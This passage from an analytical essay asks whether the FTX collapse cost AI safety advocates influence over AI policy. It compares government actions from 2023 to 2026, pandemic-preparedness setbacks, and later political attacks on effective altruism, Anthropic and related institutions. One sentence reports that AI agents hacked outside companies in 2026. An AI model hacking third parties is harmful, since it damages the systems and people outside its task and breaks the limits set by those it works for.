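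But the measure was in trouble before FTX collapsed. Governor Gavin Newsom was up for re-election in 2022 and did not want a tax increase on the same ballot. The campaign gave in and deliberately submitted its signatures a day late, which moved the vote to 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s public health tax is dead for the year* (2022). The campaign received its last cash donation in about August 2022. The state's budget then went from a record surplus to a huge deficit, and Henderson himself thought the public had turned sharply against pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy said only that it was not supporting the measure for 2023 and 2024.

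The measure faced all those other obstacles, but allies also fell silent and donors stayed away, which are signs of political damage. AI safety showed no comparable signs in 2023. This is probably because Bankman-Fried had started and half-funded the California campaign, so supporters could not easily separate it from him, whereas the advisers behind Biden's reporting rule mostly depended on Moskovitz's money and their own careers.

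Pandemic prevention suffered a larger defeat in Washington, one that had little to do with FTX, when the main federal preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, expired on 30 September 2023. Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) attributes the lapse to hard-line House Republicans, who wanted spending cuts and a commission on vaccine injuries, and to a separate dispute between the parties over drug shortages. More than 100 organisations led by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked Congress to renew the law. Congress kept the programmes going with short-term funding, as it had when the law lapsed before. Two House members introduced another renewal bill in November 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026).

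ChatGPT and a tired public may not fully explain why AI safety won in 2023 and pandemic prevention lost, because the two also depended on different kinds of approval. The preparedness law needed a vote in Congress, and AI safety got almost nothing from Congress that year either. Its main American gain was an order that Biden could sign alone.

That order offers a better comparison because it contained a pandemic measure, the rule on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Many of the same people wanted both this rule and the reporting rule for AI models, and FTX had tainted their biosecurity work more than their AI work. The screening rule got into the order a month after the preparedness law lapsed. Being attached to AI, the White House's most urgent concern, seems to have helped the rule more than the scandal hurt it. The rule also cost little, which must have made it easier to include.

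### The European Union, the G7 and China

Governments outside Britain and the United States were just as aware of ChatGPT but had fewer advisers from effective altruism. If those advisers were essential, these governments should have done less about advanced AI. If the collapse of FTX did great damage that went unnoticed, they might have done more, because effective altruism's reputation mattered less to them.

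The European Union did do more, at least in law. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Later that year, national governments began discussing clauses on general-purpose systems, and ChatGPT made those clauses urgent. In May 2023 members of the European Parliament backed a draft with duties for the makers of large language models, according to a timeline by Verdict (2023).

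Sam Altman complained that the draft was "over-regulating" and said OpenAI might leave the European market, then took this back the next day. In November the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace the duties on powerful models with codes of conduct. They failed, and negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. The law requires makers of all general-purpose models to document them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its maker to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

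These duties are stronger than Biden's in three ways. The threshold is a tenth of his, companies must run tests, not just report the results of any they have run, and a new president cannot cancel the law with a signature. The duties took effect later, though, in August 2025.

The scandal probably did not hold AI safety back in Washington. Before FTX fell, Europe already had a bill moving through a legislature that was willing to pass it, and the United States did not. That difference is enough to explain why Europe got a law. The European case counts more heavily against the claim that the American network was essential, but it doesn't refute that claim, because the Future of Life Institute had been lobbying in Brussels for clauses on general-purpose AI, and its concerns overlapped heavily with those of effective altruists.

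Little happened at the national level in Sweden, which is also in the EU, even though Max Tegmark and the mathematician Olle Häggström warned about AI there. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a Swedish parliament that stayed relatively quiet while the EU took the lead. The government concentrated on education, democracy and the media, and asked a new media agency to teach citizens about AI and disinformation. Swedish politicians could leave the harder questions to Brussels, which may be why the warnings had so little effect on them.

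The G7's focus on AI moved from general values to dangerous abilities in a little over five months. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders called for "guardrails" on advanced AI to protect human rights, privacy and personal data, Verdict reports. They also started talks known as the Hiroshima process. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, they published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies. Under the code, developers should look for several of the dangers that worried AI safety advocates, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves.

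China went furthest in controlling AI services before their release. Its regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final rules in July, which took effect in August. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service's output had to reflect "core socialist values". The rules exempted research that companies did not offer to the public, although AI safety advocates would most want controls there.

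Neither effective altruists nor the Western scientists who warned about extinction had a visible part in China's AI rules. China finished binding rules on AI-generated images, audio and text five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it did not offer in China. The new technology gave the Chinese government more to regulate, and the government acted on its existing fear of speech it could not control.

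### Factors present and results obtained

The table below compares the cases, and its ratings are rough judgments. "Exposure to FTX" means how easily the scandal could have hurt the people asking for action.

| Case | Public attention | Famous people warning | Network linked to effective altruism | Exposure to FTX | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2014–15 | Low | Yes | Hardly any | None yet | No government measure |
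| AI in the US, 2021 to October 2022 | Low | Few | Strong | None yet | Non-binding principles, chip restrictions |
| AI in the US, 2023 | High | Yes | Strong | Some | Reporting duty, small institute |
| AI in Britain, 2023 | High | Yes, in person | Moderate | Some | Summit, well-funded institute |
| AI in the EU, 2023 | High | Yes | Thin | Little | Agreement on binding rules for powerful models |
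| AI in Sweden, 2023 | High | Yes | Thin | Little | Left mainly to the EU |
| AI in the G7, 2023 | High | Yes | Varied by country | Little | Voluntary code |
| AI in China, 2023 | High | No visible role | Hardly any | Hardly any | Binding rules, mainly on content |
| Pandemics in Congress, 2021 to October 2022 | Fading | Yes | Strong | None yet | No $30 billion |
| Pandemics in Congress, after FTX | Fading | Yes | Weaker | Heavy for one group | New office, main law lapsed |
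| Pandemics in California, after FTX | Fading | Few | Collapsed | Very heavy | Measure withdrawn |

High public attention comes closest to being necessary. No government in the table adopted a measure aimed at the most capable AI models without it, unless the American chip restrictions count. But it was not sufficient to get what AI safety advocates wanted. Attention was also high in China, which adopted rules on content, and in Sweden, which took very little national action.

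Famous people warned about AI in 2015 and governments did not act, so famous messengers were plainly not sufficient. It is harder to test whether they were necessary, because by June 2023 every government had heard the same warnings from the same people. China acted without them, but on different dangers from the ones they described. They seem to have contributed to the policy gains, and to have been important in Britain, where Sunak cited them to justify a summit.

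The network mainly affected the content of the policies. It was not enough to produce the gains by itself, since it had failed to secure $30 billion for pandemics and had failed to get a rule on frontier AI before ChatGPT. The European law suggests that a government could adopt strong rules with a much thinner network. But without Matheny and Alstott, Biden's order might well have covered fake voices and biased software but not large training runs.

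The cases also suggest that it mattered whether a government had a quick legal route to a rule, which none of the three explanations covers. Biden had the Defense Production Act, the Europeans had a bill in progress, and China's regulators could issue rules themselves. Where AI safety needed an entirely new statute, as in Congress and the British Parliament, it did not get one in 2023. This factor seems to predict the legal strength of each result better than attention, messengers or networks do.

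The scandal did the most visible damage to campaigns that had belonged to Bankman-Fried and depended on his money. Where the connection was looser, as it was for AI, the comparisons show no damage large enough to stand out, but they are too crude to rule out a smaller effect, like the 2 points in the invented example.

The eleven rows also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because several cases differ in more than one factor and the governments watched and copied each other. Sunak met the heads of the AI companies three days after the Hiroshima summit ended, and Verdict cites the G7 discussions as one reason for his change of attitude. British officials then described their approach as a middle way between a "draconian" EU and a "blasé" United States. The parliamentary committee that asked for a British AI bill feared that other countries' rules would become the default, according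 to Seger. After Bletchley, Britain's cyber security agency and 22 foreign agencies jointly issued guidelines on secure AI.

Copying matters most in the European case, which is the best evidence against the importance of the American network. Less than six weeks after Biden's order used computing power as a threshold, negotiators in Brussels agreed to do the same. If they took the idea from Washington, the network helped shape the European law too.

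## Whether the cost was only postponed

The comparison cases mostly end in 2023, so they cannot show whether damage came later. Three explanations of that year remain possible. The FTX scandal may never have reduced AI safety's influence on governments. It may have reduced that influence, but ChatGPT raised it so much that nobody noticed the loss. Or the scandal may have given opponents a way to attack AI safety that they had little reason to use until it had won something worth opposing.

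Delayed damage from FTX is easier to test for than hidden damage. If it occurred, opponents should have later used FTX, or the label "effective altruist", against the policies of 2023 or the people behind them, and somebody should have lost a job, a meeting or a rule as a result. These losses should also be greater than the same opponents could have caused without the scandal, which is the hardest part to establish.

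It helps to count mentions of FTX and of effective altruism separately. A critic who brings up Bankman-Fried is using the scandal, but one who complains about effective altruists may be relying on people's memory of it or may just dislike the movement's views on animals, foreign aid or extinction.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Two of its three independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman was back in charge before the end of the month, and both directors left the board.

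Commentators connected the OpenAI crisis with FTX at once. Roberts (2023) pointed out that start-ups led by men called Sam had fallen into crisis in two successive Novembers. Roberts called this a funny coincidence, but the article's headline, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, treated the crisis as a second blow to the movement. *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023), in the British magazine spiked, went further. It described Bankman-Fried's donations and complained that politicians, civil servants and think tanks were "dancing to their mad tunes". This was less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, so if the cost was postponed, the delay was short.

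Others blamed the movement without relying on FTX. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* traced the board's safety concerns to the movement's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* was more careful. It accepted that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement, whose online forum mentioned them 87 and 24 times respectively. It also rejected OpenAI's earlier claim that none of its directors were effective altruists. But it objected to describing Ilya Sutskever, another director, as sympathetic to the movement only because he worried about AI, since Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking would also count as sympathisers by that standard.

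Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, whatever its cause, gave critics of effective altruism a grievance unrelated to fraud. FTX's collapse had shown that a famous effective altruist could steal from customers, which has little bearing on how to regulate AI. The OpenAI crisis seemed to show that effective altruists with formal power over an AI company might put billions of dollars of investors' money at risk, which AI investors had much more reason to remember. Later critics could cite either event, and they would probably have had enough to attack the movement with even if FTX had never failed.

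### Lobbying and Cruz's letter in 2024

*The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a Daily Beast article from March 2024, comes close to what the postponed-cost reading predicts. It attacked RAND's part in the executive order, the new American safety institute, and the institute's plan to hire Paul Christiano, who had earlier joined the British taskforce. It mentioned effective altruism, Moskovitz's money and FTX, and said that many people avoided the movement's label because Bankman-Fried had funded it. Staff at NIST, the agency that housed the institute, were reportedly close to mutiny over Christiano, but they objected to his beliefs, particularly his estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe once AI reaches human level. The Commerce Department still gave him the job in April.

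By then, AI safety was losing support in Congress for other reasons. Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists presented AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path" and said that more of his colleagues now doubted the danger. Ted Lieu, its Democratic co-chair, had called himself "freaked out" in 2023 but now wanted someone to tell him exactly what harm a law would prevent.

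This was a real loss of influence within months of the gains. But the lobbyists' main arguments were about money and China. These arguments did not depend on who had paid for AI safety research, and companies facing new rules would have made them anyway.

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. His letter, which the committee published, is mainly about censorship, although it is the most direct attack by a senior politician on the origins of Biden's order and so should be a good place to find a postponed cost. Cruz argued that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked, and now saw AI regulation as a new way to do the same. He described section 4 of the order, which contained the reporting rules, as a plan "to control speech",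 and called NIST's safety standards "woke". He also objected to RAND's research on disinformation for the Department of Homeland Security.

Cruz also complained that RAND had close ties to companies that would benefit from the order. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic, and McCauley, who had just left OpenAI's board, also worked for RAND. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife. He claimed that leaders of these organisations and companies were funding Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

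The text of Cruz's letter mentions effective altruism once, in a description of McCauley, and never mentions FTX. This is surprising, because the fraud was by then two years old and widely known. Bankman-Fried had also been one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, so mentioning him would have suited a partisan letter about who had influenced Biden. Perhaps Cruz's staff found nothing that connected FTX to RAND, or thought that conservative voters cared more about censorship.

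Cruz also wrote to federal agencies that year about outside organisations paying the salaries of government staff. The letters named Moskovitz and accused AI companies of influencing policy "from the inside", the Washington Examiner reports. Here, too, he objected to a conflict of interest.

### Attacks from the Trump administration

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the supposed plot as a $1 billion network of effective altruist billionaires, with Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz among its backers. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors. Bankman-Fried was among them, but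 she named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest.

As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in so many ways that this is almost no evidence of donors' influence. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Sacks was mostly attacking its spending on public persuasion, and that complaint didn't depend on FTX.

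Reporters also returned to the Horizon Institute. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described the institute's money from Moskovitz, including $11.8 million in 2023, and its founders' ties to the movement. The article again mainly alleged a conflict of interest, this time over limits on selling advanced chips to China, and did not mention FTX.

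The article also gives evidence that the label had not ruined Horizon. The institute had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited from it. One Republican host, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether its Horizon fellow had helped write the bill.

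The harshest official attack came on 27 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. In his statement, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism". He also attacked "Big Tech" and "unelected tech executives", but not FTX.

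The argument had begun over how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude. The company's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says it had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Months of negotiations had failed. Hegseth used the label to insult a supplier that had turned him down, and there is no sign that he would have accepted the refusal from a company without links to the movement.

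Two months later, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director of the American safety institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration forced him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. If the first account is right, an association closely related to the label had a clear political cost, because an institution that AI safety had gained in 2023 turned away one of the field's own people. But his removal came just after the quarrel over weapons and surveillance, which is a more likely cause than anything Bankman-Fried did.

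### The campaign of September 2026

Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026, after the heads of several leading laboratories called for slower AI development. Those calls came after AI agents had hacked outside companies. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the administration's main argument was the danger of falling behind China. The article mentions Bankman-Fried as background.

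A Trump political adviser then wrote a memo that circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo claimed the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. The memo named Dario Amodei as one of the network's builders, although he denies belonging to the movement. It mentioned Bankman-Fried but did not connect him with its list of unpopular causes.

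Some columnists used FTX more directly. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, used the exchange's old investment in Anthropic to criticize the company. Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, called the movement the atheist religion of a global technology elite seeking influence over AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), writing from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the movement had given rich people in Silicon Valley an excuse to hoard wealth.

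The table below shows which themes appear in seven of the attacks since 2023. The entries for Sacks and the White House memo are based on press accounts.

| Attack | FTX | Effective altruism | Rich donors or their foundations | Company interests | Censorship | Party politics or culture war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cruz's letter to RAND, September 2024 | No | Once | Yes | Yes | Main theme | Yes |
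| Sacks, November 2025 (Roytburg) | Yes | Yes | Main theme | No | No | No |
| Washington Examiner on Horizon, late 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hegseth, February 2026 (*Department of War*) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Washington Examiner on Matheny and Buchanan, April 2026 | No | No | Yes | Main theme | No | No |
| White House memo, September 2026 (Curi and Caputo) | In passing | Main theme | In passing | Yes | No | Yes |

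Six of the seven mention effective altruism and three mention FTX, but the fraud isn't the main complaint in any of them. Rich donors and company interests come up more often than FTX. The selection leaves out columns such as Strom's, so it probably understates how often commentators mentioned Bankman-Fried. It does include the main attacks by people with power over policy.

### Would the attacks have come anyway?

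A rival explanation is that AI safety's policy gains themselves provoked the attacks. Rules cost companies money, so a field that wins them makes opponents of people who had ignored it. On this view, AI safety would have faced much the same opposition after 2023 even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

The timing of the attacks matched AI safety's demands more closely than news about FTX. The campaign of September 2026 began within days of the laboratories' call for a slowdown, while Bankman-Fried's failed appeal that June had set off nothing similar. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation, and says the administration feared that a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

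Opponents also attacked people with no special connection to the scandal. In late 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee with about $100 million from the AI industry, chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on AI safety standards. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the attention initially helped his campaign. The committee targeted him because of his law, as the rival explanation predicts.

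Opponents of AI safety can discredit its advocates with labels other than "effective altruist". Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* accuses industry operatives of insinuating that these advocates are helping China. If the FTX scandal had not damaged effective altruism's reputation, opponents could have used that insinuation, or Cruz's accusation about censorship, instead.

The best comparison is with the AI ethics camp, which had fought effective altruism for years and had no part in the scandal. Both camps made gains under Biden and lost ground under Trump. If FTX had been an important cause of AI safety's later losses, the ethics camp should have done better. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, reports that NIST told scientists working with the American institute to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the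 skills it expected of them. An executive order also called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a demand aimed more at work on fairness than at tests for biological weapons.

The same change of government accounts for the largest single loss, Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025. A month later, cuts at NIST put the American institute's staff at risk. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had spent the summer of 2023 trying to keep officials focused on algorithmic bias, defended the institute, telling Fortune (2025) that closing it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". A group that has been politically damaged usually loses allies, but in this case a former competitor defended one of AI safety's gains.

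Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour had replaced Sunak's government by then, and neither party was running against effective altruism. Rachovitsa attributes the change to a new policy of following American priorities, and regrets that both institutes now concentrate on security. That focus was a loss for people who wanted research on bias and social harm. It mattered less to those who mainly feared dangerous models, since security work includes testing whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks.

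### Sunak, Clifford and access to power

If the FTX scandal had later hurt the people behind the gains of 2023, their careers should show it. Rishi Sunak, who called the Bletchley summit, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Former British ministers must ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments about such posts. In its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee called Sunak "the driving force" behind the summit. It noted that he had met Anthropic only once in a small group, at the Downing Street meeting of May 2023, and found no reason to see the job as a reward for his decisions in office.

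The committee worried about lobbying and inside knowledge. It barred Sunak from lobbying the British government for Anthropic for two years after he left office, and from advising the company on British government contracts. Sunak promised to give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee mentioned neither effective altruism nor FTX's old stake in Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because its job was to judge conflicts of interest, not the company's early investors.

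Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley, joined Anthropic in 2026 to run its international affairs, and this time there was a backlash. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* complained that a man hired to promote British technology would now compete with British start-ups for an American giant. Clifford had planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, but then announced he would step down after six months as interim chair. He said nobody had asked him to resign. He therefore gave up a public position over his connection with Anthropic, but the objection was to American corporate power.

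The two appointments show that a company with well-known links to both FTX and effective altruism was a respectable employer for people with reputations to protect. They don't prove that AI safety kept its influence, because Anthropic was by then one of the world's leading AI companies, and a former prime minister needed no sympathy for effective altruism to work there. The appointments also gave new support to critics who had said in 2023 that the industry was too close to the governments that were supposed to oversee it.

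Officials in Washington were willing to overlook the label when they needed something. Seven weeks after Hegseth called his decision final, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was preparing to meet Amodei about Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, according to Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent feared what the model could do to the financial system, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles helped reopen contact with the company. Urgency seems to have had much the same effect after ChatGPT's release.

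Anthropic's access to the White House still had limits. When its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The refusal fits the definition of a political cost. The reason was cultural distance, and perhaps party, since Trump's allies thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats. Democrats were friendlier to the company, and Senator Chris Coons defended its limits on surveillance and weapons as "commonsense policies" in a statement from his office, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026).

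### How much FTX added to the label

The record supports only a weak version of the claim that FTX's collapse harmed AI safety later instead of in 2023. Opponents used the label "effective altruist" against people and organisations connected with the gains of 2023, and by 2026 the label was appearing alongside serious penalties. But opponents seldom based their attacks on the fraud, and none of the lost jobs, meetings or rules can be traced to it with any confidence.

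FTX may still have made the label a more useful insult for them. The collapse introduced many people to effective altruism, and Rethink Priorities' surveys had found that the few Americans who knew of both it and FTX thought much less of the movement. That bad reputation could explain why Anthropic's leaders have worked so hard to avoid the label. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", although her husband had run Open Philanthropy. However, the White House memo mostly listed opinions that its author expected Americans to find absurd, and the author could have listed them even if there had been no fraud.

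The label has also become a way to cast doubt on new allies. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner asked in *From effective altruists to MAGA* whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, was fronting a campaign for AI regulation started by effective altruists. Such suspicion could do lasting harm, because a law on AI will need Republican votes. It would work even on readers who have forgotten Bankman-Fried, since the accusation is that somebody is hiding who runs the campaign.

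So far the attacks have not made the public less worried about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign against effective altruism began. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to inspire the movement, cites The Economist's finding that most people familiar with its ideas support them in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). But people who know a movement's ideas well often liked it already, and they are not the audience Trump's officials were addressing.

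Some of the pressure to drop the effective altruism label now comes from people who want stricter limits on AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on 19 November 2026, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. The next day, Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) explained the movement to people curious about *The Altruists*, a new Netflix series on Bankman-Fried's downfall. The series may revive the connection with FTX for a large audience, but Williams's objection doesn't depend on it.
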